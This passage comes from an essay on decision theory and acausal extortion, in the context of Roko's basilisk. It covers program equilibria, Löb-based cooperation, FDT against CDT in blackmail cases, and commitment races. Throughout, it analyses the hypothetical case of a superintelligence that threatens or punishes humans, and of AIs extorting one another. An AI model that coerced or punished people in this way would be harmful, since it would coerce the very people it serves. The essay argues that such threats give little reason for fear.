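The two programs match, so both cooperate, and with the payoffs used earlier each player gets $10. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most $1. Neither player can gain by switching, so Tennenholtz calls this pair of programs a program equilibrium. The players cooperate even though they play only once and have no reputation to protect.

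Tennenholtz also proved, much more generally, that any possible outcome of a game can be a program equilibrium as long as it gives every player at least her threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff that the other players can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. To reach such an outcome, the players all submit programs that specify it. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs hold her to her threat point.

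The theorem applies to Alice and Bob if Alice's program chooses whether to pay and Bob's chooses whether to fell the orchard, although the paper doesn't discuss extortion. Suppose the orchard is worth $50,000 to Alice. The worst Bob can do is fell it whether or not she pays. Her best response is then to keep her money, so her threat point is a loss of $50,000. Bob's threat point is zero, because Alice can refuse to pay, and his best response is then to spare the trees.

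If Alice pays and Bob spares the orchard, she loses $10,000 and he gains it. Both do better than their threat points, so successful extortion is a program equilibrium. But if Alice pays nothing and Bob still spares the orchard, both get zero. That is well above her threat point and equal to his, so it is also a program equilibrium. Extortion can therefore succeed when each side can read all of the other's code, but it doesn't have to.

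The program that looks for an exact copy of itself is also fragile. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two such programs would defect against each other if one contained an extra, irrelevant comment, or if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. If knowing enough about a superintelligence required finding an exact copy of oneself, no human could ever do it, but researchers have since found less demanding ways for programs to cooperate.

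### Proof in place of simulation

A program could run its opponent's program and respond to the output, instead of comparing the two texts. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs of this kind in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave the same way. But if Alice's program runs Bob's and Bob's runs Alice's, each waits for the other's output and neither ever finishes.

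Critch's programs instead try to prove things about each other. The simplest, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If the opponent always cooperates, the proof is very short and FairBot finds it easily. It is harder to see what happens when FairBot plays against another FairBot.

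If the maximum proof length is large enough, both FairBots find a proof that the other will cooperate, and so both cooperate. This is surprising because each seems to be waiting for proof that the other will cooperate, so one would expect both searches to run out and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and every one either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

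The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if there is a proof that these programs cooperate, then they cooperate". Löb's theorem implies that the system can also prove outright that they cooperate. The conditional statement is true of two FairBots because each is written to cooperate when it finds such a proof. The original theorem allows proofs of any length, which no real computer could search through, so Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

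FairBot can cooperate with programs that aren't copies of it. Critch showed that a wide range of programs will cooperate with one another if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and if each allows long enough proofs. FairBot also can't be exploited, because there is no valid proof that a defector will cooperate. It benefits from cooperating before it makes the move, when its opponent reads its code and predicts what it will do. Critch concludes that CDT is inadequate for describing programs like these.

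Payor's Lemma gives a simpler route to the same kind of cooperation. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains it using a group of people. Let *x* be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates", and let □*x* mean that the group can prove *x*. Then □*x* → *x* means that if the group can prove it will cooperate, it really will. The post calls a group like this trustworthy. It adds that this is a substantial claim, since a program that checks proofs can have bugs and people can fail to understand themselves. The symbol ⊢ marks a statement that the logical system proves. The lemma is:

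If ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*.

If one can prove that the group will cooperate when it verifies its own trustworthiness, then one can prove that the group will cooperate. Besides ordinary logic, the proof uses two rules. Necessitation allows a system that has proved a statement to prove that the statement is provable. Distributivity means that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then so is B.

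| Step | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢ *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. | True by logic alone |
| 2 | ⊢ □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | If the group can prove that it cooperates, it can prove that it is trustworthy. | Step 1, with necessitation and distributivity |
| 3 | ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | If the group can prove that it is trustworthy, it cooperates. | The assumption |
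| 4 | ⊢ □*x* → *x* | The group is trustworthy. | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) | The group can prove that it is trustworthy. | Step 4, with necessitation |
| 6 | ⊢ *x* | The group cooperates. | Steps 3 and 5 |

Step 1 uses a weak sense of "trustworthy". A group is untrustworthy only if it proves that it will cooperate and then doesn't, so a group that cooperates cannot be untrustworthy. Step 4 removes the apparent circularity because the group's trustworthiness follows from the assumption, so nobody has to cooperate first on faith. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the lemma can be used to build agents that cooperate and cannot be exploited, without using Löb's theorem.

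The lemma doesn't require *x* to be something everybody likes, so *x* could be "Alice pays and Bob spares the orchard". But the assumption in step 3 would then hold only if Alice were an agent who pays once she and Bob have verified their trustworthiness in this sense, and if both had access to a proof that she is. Programs can have this property because somebody wrote them that way and others can check the code. Nobody can check the code of a human being, or of a superintelligence that hasn't been written yet.

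These proofs also don't allow for partial knowledge. A human thinking about a future AI could at best judge what it will probably do, and the theory of cooperation based on such judgments is unfinished. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that Löb's theorem fails in self-referential theories that deal with uncertainty about logic. Payor's Lemma needs only the two rules above, so it might still hold in such theories. But LessWrong's wiki entry on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still treats a version with probabilities as unsettled, even for agents that have each other's source code.

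### Whether a short argument is enough

Anyone can follow six lines, which is a problem for Arnold's argument. His post quotes Critch on why distant civilisations would mostly not use simulations to reach agreements. A civilisation that simulates another may find that the other is simulating it, and so on without end. Written arguments can refer to themselves without this regress, as Payor's Lemma does, and they take much less computing power. So if humans were supposed to be safe because they can't simulate a superintelligence, Critch seems to have shown that they wouldn't need to simulate one.

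Arnold included the passage to help frightened readers, but one of them noticed this difficulty in a comment. The commenter had been thinking about acausal extortion for about ten months and wrote that replacing simulations with arguments "honestly makes it a bit more scary now". Arnold says that the topic is unsettled. He has heard people argue that superintelligences would use a mix of techniques, or neither simulations nor proofs, and he thinks that humans probably can't take part in such dealings yet.

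In April 2026, the poster who had argued with tailcalled about instrumental convergence developed the objection in a long LessWrong post, which other users voted down to −8. The poster argues that most of a superintelligence's mind has no bearing on whether it would punish people, so predicting that decision only requires modeling the part of the mind that makes it. According to the poster, the argument for the basilisk contains all the relevant complexity of that part, and a human can clearly understand that argument.

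The low score doesn't refute the poster's argument, and the poster is right that predicting a decision doesn't require a model of the whole mind. A chess beginner can't foresee most of a grandmaster's moves, but can be almost sure that the grandmaster will take a free queen. If Arnold means that a human would have to simulate an entire superintelligence to predict anything it does, his requirement is too strict.

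The beginner can predict that move because players of every strength would agree that it is obviously good. But to predict that an AI will punish people for what they did before it existed, one has to be confident about which decision theory the AI follows and whether bluffing would serve it better. People who have thought about these questions for years disagree about them.

The argument that a human can follow may also differ from the one that determines what the AI does. If a student and a mathematician work through the same valid proof of a theorem, they will agree that it is true for the same reason. But if the student has made a mistake, or the mathematician has seen a consideration that the student missed, we can't infer the mathematician's conclusion from the student's. A superintelligence could likewise understand the case for punishing people, then reject it for a reason that no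 human has thought of.

The poster anticipates the reply that the AI could perhaps go through the human's reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignore the result. The poster accepts that this might work under evidential decision theory (EDT), but thinks that logical decision theories rule it out, because under them the same logical process determines both what the human concludes and what the AI should do. On this view, if the AI could reject the argument, the human must have been wrong to find it sound.

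That last step is correct, but it doesn't support the basilisk argument. Humans often mistake unsound arguments for sound ones. The poster has shown that if a human reasons correctly about the AI, her conclusion will match its choice. The threat also needs a reason to think that a human who concludes "it will punish" has reasoned correctly. The poster adds that the AI's bluff would fail if people saw through it, but that gives the AI a reason to punish only if a real threat would have worked on the same people.

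The poster also makes a concession that weakens the case: the answer "yes" to whether punishing people would benefit the AI would validate itself, but the answer "no" might do so too. Similarly, paying and not paying are both equilibria in the orchard game. The poster leans towards "yes" because so many people have been deeply disturbed by the idea and have remained so after hearing the counterarguments. Their distress is real, but they would presumably have felt it whatever the future AI was going to be like.

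Critch's results do not remove the need for information either. FairBot can be short because it receives its opponent's complete source code, and its cooperation theorem requires the maximum proof length to increase with the length of that code. Reasoning about an opponent may take far less computing than simulating it, but the reasoner still needs to know what the opponent is. Critch describes reading each other's source code as "an extreme scenario for two humans, but trivial for computer systems". A superintelligence might one day know a human in similar detail, but that would not give the human similar knowledge of the superintelligence. Critch's later argument about distant civilisations does cover agents whose code nobody has, but it concerns norms that a great many of them might share, not what one particular agent would do to one particular person.

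A commenter under Arnold's post gives another reason why reading about decision theory is not dangerous. Understanding a decision theory, even deeply, is different from implementing it. An economist can describe exactly what a perfectly selfish trader would do and still give money to charity. Similarly, a person who has studied timeless decision theory can describe how its followers would respond to one another without becoming one herself, and without her forecasts becoming copies of anything in a superintelligence's mind.

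This reply is correct but limited, because the target of a threat doesn't have to follow a logical decision theory to give in. Alice pays Bob before he decides what to do about the trees, and her payment causes him to spare them, so she would pay even if she followed CDT, as long as she believed the threat. An ordinary person convinced that an AI would punish her might give in for the same reason. Whether that would give the AI a reason to follow through depends on whether her conviction is related to what the AI is actually like.

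### How accurate a guess has to be

The last comment under Arnold's post asks why the target must know so much about the AI, if even a slight rise in compliance might make punishment worthwhile. Putting a number on her knowledge helps to answer this. Suppose a target first judges whether a threat is real. If she thinks it is real, she complies with a chance of 0.2, and if she thinks it is a bluff, she ignores it. Let *a* be the chance that she judges correctly, and assume it is the same for real threats and bluffs. Then

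chance of complying if the threat is real: *p* = 0.2*a*

chance of complying if it is a bluff: *b* = 0.2(1 − *a*)

Follow-through pays, as before, only if (*p* − *b*)*g* > (1 − *p*)*c*. With a gain *g* of 10 and a cost *c* of 1, this becomes

4*a* − 2 > 1 − 0.2*a*

so *a* has to be greater than 3/4.2, or about 71%. The threatener would have to face somebody who is right about such threats well over two-thirds of the time. It is hard to believe that any human could do this for a superintelligence that nobody has built. But if *c* is 0.01, the condition is

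4*a* − 2 > 0.01 − 0.002*a*

and the threshold falls to about 50.2%. Here are some other values, including a target who is much less likely to comply:

| Cost of punishing (*c*) | Chance of complying if she thinks the threat is real | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 71.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 50.2% |
| 1 | 0.05 | No accuracy is enough |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 51.0% |

In the fourth row, even a target who is never wrong complies so rarely that the threatener would lose more by punishing refusals than it would gain from compliance. Otherwise, if the threatener loses little enough by punishing, the target's predictions need to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The commenter is therefore partly right, because the target needs very strong knowledge only when the threatener loses a fair amount by punishing. If a superintelligence loses almost nothing, the objection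 works only if humans predict superintelligences no better than chance, or so little better that the difference doesn't matter.

An experiment could not realistically settle this. Even if researchers had superintelligences of both kinds to test people on, they would need roughly 200,000 judgements to tell an accuracy of 50.2% from luck. The case therefore has to rest on where a person's guess could come from.

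"Better than chance" here means distinguishing superintelligences that would punish people for failing to help create them from those that wouldn't, more reliably than guessing would. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 possible superintelligences would never punish anybody for this. A person who assumes that all of them are harmless will be right 99% of the time, but she can't tell the hundredth from the rest. Because she assumes that it is harmless too, it would gain nothing from her by punishing her.

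In ordinary life, people acquire that ability from evidence that the threatener's character helped produce. The shopkeeper has seen the windows the gang broke. The driver in Parfit's desert can see the stranded man's face, and Alice has Bob's program. A person worrying about a future superintelligence has a blog post, perhaps a few forum threads, and her own imagination. These would all be the same even if the AI that eventually exists were going to behave differently. This is the best support for the claim that her guess is no better than chance, and it holds however clever she is.

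Someone close to the building of an AI might predict its behavior a little better. If she knew that its designers wanted it to be ruthless, she could reasonably expect it to be, and she might be right more than half the time. But she would be guessing from the designers' plans, which would be the same whether or not the AI later punished anyone. An AI that followed a logical decision theory would take into account only the part of her guess that came from working out its decision. One that followed EDT might at first treat its own choice as evidence of what she had guessed. But once it knew how its designers had built it, its choice would give it little further evidence about her guess.

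That leaves logic itself as a possible link. There may be a correct answer to whether a superintelligence should punish people in this situation. If careful human reasoning tends even slightly towards correct answers, a careful person's guess might depend very slightly on what the AI will do. Nobody has ruled this out, but nobody has shown that human reasoning tends towards the correct answer on this question either. People who are easily frightened may find the argument for punishment convincing whether or not it is correct, and others may reject it because it sounds absurd. If such errors made people *less* likely to believe in the threats that were real, their accuracy would be below 50%, and the AI would lose compliance as well as resources by following through.

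So Yudkowsky's claim about what anybody on Earth knows is well supported if it means that no human is anywhere near Alice's position. He presented it as his present understanding, without proof. A proof would be hard to find because, by the calculation, when punishing takes almost no resources, an extremely weak link between a person's guess and the AI's policy would in principle be enough. Ruling out every such link is much harder than showing that humans are poor predictors. The calculation also assumes that a target who believes in the threat will sometimes comply. If she never does, *p* is zero no matter how much she knows.

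## Refusing all threats as a policy

If Bob can tell from reading Alice's program that she would never leave him money under threat, he has no reason to threaten her. How well she can predict him makes no difference, because she would refuse even if she knew he would carry out the threat.

Yudkowsky made this argument in one sentence of his angry 2010 reply to Roko, which LessWrong reproduces. He wrote that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which people "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He conceded that nobody had yet proved this formally. He would have left any worthwhile acausal trades to a friendly superintelligence. He thought it would probably also cancel out whatever real extortionists gained, removing their motive to try.

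LessWrong's article suggests that the best general response to extortion is to credibly precommit to never giving in, even when giving in would be better in the short term. It compares this to keeping trade agreements when breaking them would be profitable.

But successful extortion is also an equilibrium in the orchard game. To insist on the equilibrium she prefers, Alice has to be willing to refuse even a threat that Bob would carry out. Decision theorists disagree about whether that can be rational.

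### Mechanical blackmail

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss mechanical blackmail, a case that Soares and Benja Fallenstein described in 2015. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and her target. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000.

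The program automatically sends the target a letter when it starts, and the blackmailer cannot stop it once it is running. She can perfectly predict the target's response to the letter, and she starts the program only if the target would pay. When the letter arrives, should the target pay?

The letter makes this ordinary blackmail rather than acausal extortion, but the case is useful because it isolates the target's choice. The program determines whether the threat is carried out, so the blackmailer never has to make that decision.

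A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) pays, because the program is already running and paying means she loses $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) also pays, because once she has the letter, learning that she paid would be much better news than learning that she refused. The blackmailer can work this out and so can safely blackmail either of them. Both would gladly have spent money beforehand on a way to bind themselves to refuse.

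A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave one answer or the other on receiving the letter:

| What her procedure outputs | What the blackmailer does | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Predicts payment and starts the program | $1,000 |
| Refuse | Predicts refusal and does nothing | $0 |

She therefore refuses, and would refuse even after receiving the letter. If the predictor is perfect, she never has to, because people who would refuse don't receive a letter.

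The advice is harder to accept if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers. A payer always gets the letter and loses $1,000. A refuser loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, which is $900 on average. FDT therefore still recommends refusing, even to someone who has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer misjudged her.

At an error rate of 0.11%, refusers would lose $1,100 on average and FDT would recommend paying. (The paper prints this rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, because the two policies break even at 0.1%.) So a follower of FDT refuses when refusers do better on average than payers, not as a matter of principle.

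### A letter that brings good news

EDT has a further weakness, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with a case called XOR blackmail. In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other, but not both".

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would mean $1,000,000 in damage. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if she received a certain letter. He sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't. The letter tells her that one of these is true.

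| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **No termites** | The letter comes and she loses $1,000 | No letter, no loss |
| **Termites** | No letter, and she loses $1,000,000 | The letter comes and she loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose she follows EDT and the letter arrives. If she pays, she can be sure the house is sound, and if she refuses, she can be sure it isn't. Paying is far better news, so she pays.

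Paying, however, doesn't affect whether a house has termites. If 1% of houses have them, people who would refuse lose an average of $10,000 to termites. People who would pay lose the same amount to termites and also pay the predictor in the other 99% of cases, for an average loss of $10,990. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that anyone able to predict a follower of EDT well enough can keep extracting money from her by offering her good news of this kind. She would pay even if she knew her own mind perfectly.

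Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. Under CDT, paying now cannot change whether the house has termites. Under FDT, a different policy would have changed whether the letter came, but not whether the house had termites.

The predictor isn't making a threat, since he has no power over the termites. CDT can therefore recommend refusing him while still recommending giving in to mechanical blackmail. Of the three theories, only FDT recommends refusing in both cases.

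### The objection that the threat has already arrived

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. He then published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented functional decision theory in a leading philosophy journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*.

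Schwarz imagines somebody who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public. She can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. She is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't discourage anybody else. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, so even a person who would refuse might be blackmailed.

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends that a blackmail victim not pay, on the grounds that people who refuse are much less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He calls the recommendation insane, but admits that neither side can prove its view from premises the other would accept.

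The mechanical blackmail figures help to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the blackmailer considers 10,000 people who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse, and again mistakes 0.09% of the refusers for payers:

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| How many get the letter | 10,000 | 9 |
| Loss for each person who gets it | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss across all 10,000 | $1,000 | $900 |

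Yudkowsky and Soares judge the policies by the bottom row of the table. Schwarz asks what one of the nine refusers should do once she has the letter. She would be $999,000 better off if she paid.

The commenter artifax objected that FDT does worse only in situations that are impossible or less likely than those in which it does better. Schwarz replied that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but that this is the wrong test. He would compare how well people choose across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them.

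Schwarz also argues that an agent can get the benefits of refusing without a new decision theory. A man might be so proud that he would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than submit to her. Refusing then has the better effects by his own values, so he refuses even if he follows CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. This is a good explanation of why real people sometimes resist threats at great cost to themselves. But in mechanical blackmail, he would have to value refusing at more than $999,000, and few people are that proud.

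### MacAskill's critique

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If someone knows for certain what each of her options would give her, she should take the best one. He argues that any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and that functional decision theory (FDT) violates it.

His example has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill whoever takes it. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she expected the player to choose the right box. If she had expected the player to choose the left box, she would have put nothing in it. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. The player can see the bomb and knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again.

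CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the left box, because people with that policy almost always find it empty and save $100. On average this is the better policy unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But she can see the bomb, so she has the same complaint as the refuser with the letter, with much more at stake, that a policy which is good for nearly everyone who has it is terrible for her.

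MacAskill also asks when a prediction depends on the reasoning of the person being predicted. Suppose a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. She might predict fairly well without modelling anyone's reasoning. On the most natural reading, FDT would treat this as a mere statistical correlation and recommend the same choice as CDT.

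A blackmailer might target English people because they usually pay. An English target's refusal would not change the blackmailer's prediction that she will pay, so functional decision theory (FDT) would presumably advise her to pay. The refusal argument works only against a threatener whose prediction depends on the target's own decision.

Schwarz and MacAskill complain that FDT doesn't explain how to work out what would have happened if a decision procedure had given a different output. A procedure's output is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what would have happened in such cases.

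### Judging acts and judging policies

The researcher Abram Demski, replying under MacAskill's critique, argued that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind how people would come to face it. In his view, a policy should be judged by how well it does on average across the possible outcomes of that process, using the probabilities from before anybody saw a letter or a bomb. By that standard, recommending the left box is not strange.

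MacAskill had objected in advance that this standard would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tried both and prefers hummus. He argued that avocado is still the better choice when judged by her earlier expectations. Demski replied that the best policy by those expectations is to order whichever sandwich she turns out to like. A policy can include responding to new information, and usually it should. It differs from ordinary advice only in unusual cases, such as when someone has predicted her response.

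Some of the disagreement is about the word "rational". MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for deciding. In chess, checkmate is the criterion for winning, but a player needs other rules to help her achieve it. CDT and EDT are meant as criteria for judging acts. To MacAskill, Yudkowsky and Soares seem mostly to be asking which procedure would make an agent's life go best, so he concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT.

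MacAskill thinks that, under causal decision theory, giving in to a blackmailer can be the right act even if the right sort of person to be is one who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept that a rational disposition could lead to an irrational act, because they think the rational act is whatever the best decision procedure recommends.

A July 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes treating the two questions as separate subjects. Decision theory would ask which choices are rational, and commitment theory would ask what it would have been good to bind oneself to do. The post points out that both sides already agree that anyone who can bind herself to refuse before a blackmailer predicts her should do so.

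Someone who bound herself to refuse before the threat arrived will refuse, however philosophers describe her choice. The dispute remains for someone who receives the letter without having bound herself, because causal decision theory (CDT) recommends paying and functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing.

Schwarz's objection is weaker against refusing acausal extortion, because the target never receives a blackmail letter. In his example, the target knows that someone is blackmailing her, so he can insist that avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. A person worrying about a future superintelligence doesn't know this. She is more like someone who wonders whether a blackmailer exists and, if so, whether he has started blackmailing people.

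### A bet about frequencies

Refusing is still risky, because a threatener may punish the refuser. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how often that happens.

Suppose threateners target half of the people who would comply, and each of those people pays 3. Compliers then lose 1.5 on average. Suppose threateners also punish a fraction *r* of the people who would refuse, and each of those people loses 100. Refusers lose 100*r* on average, so refusing is better only while *r* is below 1.5%:

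| Share of refusers punished (*r*) | Average loss for refusers | Average loss for compliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 5 | 1.5 |

More generally, if threateners target a fraction *t* of compliers, the price of complying is *d*, and the punishment costs a refuser *L*, refusing is better while

*r* < *td*/*L*.

In mechanical blackmail, *t* is 1, *d* is $1,000 and *L* is $1,000,000, which gives the break-even rate of 0.1%.

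If the harm from punishment is 10,000 instead of 100, the formula requires *r* to be below 0.015%. A threat of greater harm therefore makes refusal harder to justify, unless it also makes refusers less likely to suffer the harm. We also can't assume that *r* is zero, because a threatener might misjudge a refuser, commit itself before the refuser did, or punish people regardless of what they do. But harm that would fall equally on compliers and refusers doesn't affect the comparison, which depends only on the extra risk from refusing.

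A follower of CDT treats *r*, the chance that a real threatener is waiting for her, as fixed whatever she decides, while a follower of FDT expects *r* to be lower if she refuses, to the extent that the threatener could have foreseen her refusal.

The figures also depend on compliers paying only when someone is really threatening them. In acausal extortion they receive no message, so a person who gives in must pay whenever she *believes* there may be a threat. If every complier pays 3 whether or not a threatener exists, refusing is better when *r* is below 3%.

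Nobody has measured *r* or *t* for superintelligences. But if a person's guess about an AI has no connection with what the AI would really do, extortion would give the AI no reason to threaten or punish her, and *r* and *t* would both be zero. She would lose nothing by refusing the threat she imagined, while complying with it would still leave her worse off.

### Whether a frightened person can refuse

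A programmer can write a refusal into Alice's code, but an anxious human might doubt her own ability to keep to one. The *Reframing* post argues that people can bind themselves just by resolving to do something. Someone who resolves in the evening to get up early may do so because of that resolution, even if she doesn't feel like it in the morning. Many people fail to keep such resolutions, and the post allows that whether a person could keep one with her life at stake is an empirical question.

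Refusing acausal extortion demands much less than that. The player in MacAskill's example has to take a box with a bomb in it, and Schwarz's target has to watch her ruin approach. Someone who refuses an imagined superintelligence only has to do what she would have done anyway. She doesn't have to feel calm, win the argument in her head or stop the thought from coming back, because Bob looks at Alice's account, not at how she felt while deciding. Someone who spends two weeks terrified of the basilisk but doesn't change how she uses her money or time has still refused.

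Her refusal also doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. Suppose she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying with a real threat and no chance of complying with a bluff. In the orchard example, Bob gains 10 if she complies and pays loggers 1 to punish her if she refuses, so by threatening her he could expect to gain 0.01 and lose 0.999. If punishing her cost him almost nothing, the expected loss might be too small to deter him, but he would still need her to be more likely to comply with a real threat than with a bluff.

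Someone who has already thought about the threat may fear that it is too late to adopt a policy of refusal. This fear has some basis, because if an agent had modelled a person in detail while she was frightened and inclined to give in, her later resolve could not change the model.

The *Reframing* post replies that nobody has been predicting people's earlier selves precisely enough for this to matter. There is no evidence that anybody has. A future AI trying to work out what she was like would presumably have to rely on records, including records of what she did after she calmed down. Even a perfect model of her on her worst evening would have to be run forward to show what she eventually did. A model that stopped at her fear would predict her poorly.

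She also has little reason to fear committing too late under the different decision theories. Yudkowsky and Soares write that followers of FDT don't need to spend resources on binding themselves, because they "always act as they would have precommitted to act". On their view, a target can still refuse after receiving the letter. Under CDT, a commitment has to come early enough to influence the threatener, but an AI that followed CDT would have no reason to punish her after the fact. Being late could hurt her only if the AI cared about predictions in the way that logical decision theories describe, yet relied on an out-of-date picture of her.

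Someone who would refuse every threat doesn't need a formal precommitment. People make vows or give up options to convince somebody who can't otherwise tell what they will do. A threatener that can predict her doesn't need to see a vow, and one that can't predict her has no basis for extorting her acausally. Making a resolution might help her refuse, but the refusal is what matters. People who hear about the basilisk and ignore it have the same policy, though they may never have heard of decision theory. Somebody who once gave money out of fear hasn't bound herself to give more.

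### What nobody has proved

Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no "fair" problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, though they don't claim that it does best in every situation. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. This definition is meant to exclude cases in which somebody rewards or punishes agents for the theory they follow.

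The exclusion is still disputed. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that people who believed in FDT would be no better off if a government punished them for it. A commenter answered that one could invent such a government for any decision theory, which is why these cases are called unfair. That answer is reasonable, but it needs a precise definition of fairness, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't have one. They describe a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain follower of FDT. She will always lose, even though the game depends only on what people do. They also write that they don't know whether FDT is the best possible theory, or even how to define "best" formally.

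Extortion raises another difficulty, because it involves two agents who can each choose a policy. In his reply to MacAskill, Demski argued that updateless decision theory is optimal in a clear sense for single-player games, but he acknowledged that this doesn't cover multiplayer games. Mechanical blackmail is close to a single-player game, because the case fixes the blackmailer's rule in advance. She starts the program only if the target would pay, and refusing is the best response to that rule. A blackmailer who could choose her own rule might pick one under which refusing isn't best.

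According to a LessWrong article, nobody has formally shown that agents following any logical decision theory would give in to blackmail, or identified the situations in which they would. The article adds that if timeless or updateless decision theory turned out to be vulnerable to blackmail, that would be a reason to doubt that it was the best theory. There is also no proof, for any decision theory, that its followers are immune to extortion.

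## How agents that refuse threats could still be exploited

Humans are mostly safe from acausal extortion because they know so little about superintelligences. Two advanced AI systems might know each other far better, so ignorance would protect them much less. A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that such threats probably don't work between humans and AIs, but is "pretty worried about what happens after AI is developed". The commenter fears that other AIs might extort both AIs that share human values and AIs that don't. The commenter also thinks people probably can't solve the philosophical problems involved soon without a superintelligence's help. Partly for that reason, the commenter wants AIs whose competence at philosophy keeps up with their other abilities, so that the AIs can correct their users' mistakes.

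Refusing all threats, the obvious defence for such an AI, works only if Bob looks at Alice's policy before fixing his own and responds to it sensibly. Alice must also be able to tell a threat from an ordinary offer, and she must have adopted the right policy to begin with.

Following a logical decision theory doesn't guarantee any of this. Nate Soares's 2022 post *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* argues against the belief that agents who follow such theories are friendly. In a prisoner's dilemma against somebody who would cooperate regardless, they defect and take the larger payoff. Even when they cooperate, they still have to divide the gains, and much of the conflict between advanced agents could start over that division.

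### Committing before looking

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in rather than retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

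When two such agents meet, they enter a commitment race, in which each gains by committing itself before the other does, but both lose if their commitments clash. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

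Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learnt about the other when it commits, not on which commits earlier in time, so two agents who never exist at the same time can still race to commit. An agent that studies the other before committing may discover that the other has made a commitment it then has to give in to.

In the orchard example, Bob could commit himself to felling the trees of anyone who leaves him nothing, before working out what Alice would do. Her orchard is worth $50,000 to her, he wants $10,000, and the loggers charge $1,000. In thousands of dollars, the outcomes are:

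| | Alice refuses whatever Bob is like | Alice studies Bob and does what is best for her |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob looks first and leaves refusers alone** | No threat | She refuses, so no threat |
| **Bob commits without looking** | Alice −50, Bob −1 | Alice −10, Bob +10 |

If Bob looks first, he gets nothing from either Alice. If he commits blindly, he gains 10 from the Alice who adapts to him and loses 1 with the Alice who doesn't. On these figures, committing blindly is the better choice unless more than ten in eleven of the people he might meet are firm refusers. A firm refuser may therefore lose her orchard because Bob committed in the hope of meeting someone who would adapt.

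Alice and Bob each have a reason to commit to a policy without looking at the other's, because each wants the other to adapt. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* points out that threateners and targets both have to decide whether their strategy should depend on the other's. Cooperation among targets, for example, might break this symmetry in their favour, but the commenter thinks that other considerations could favour the threateners.

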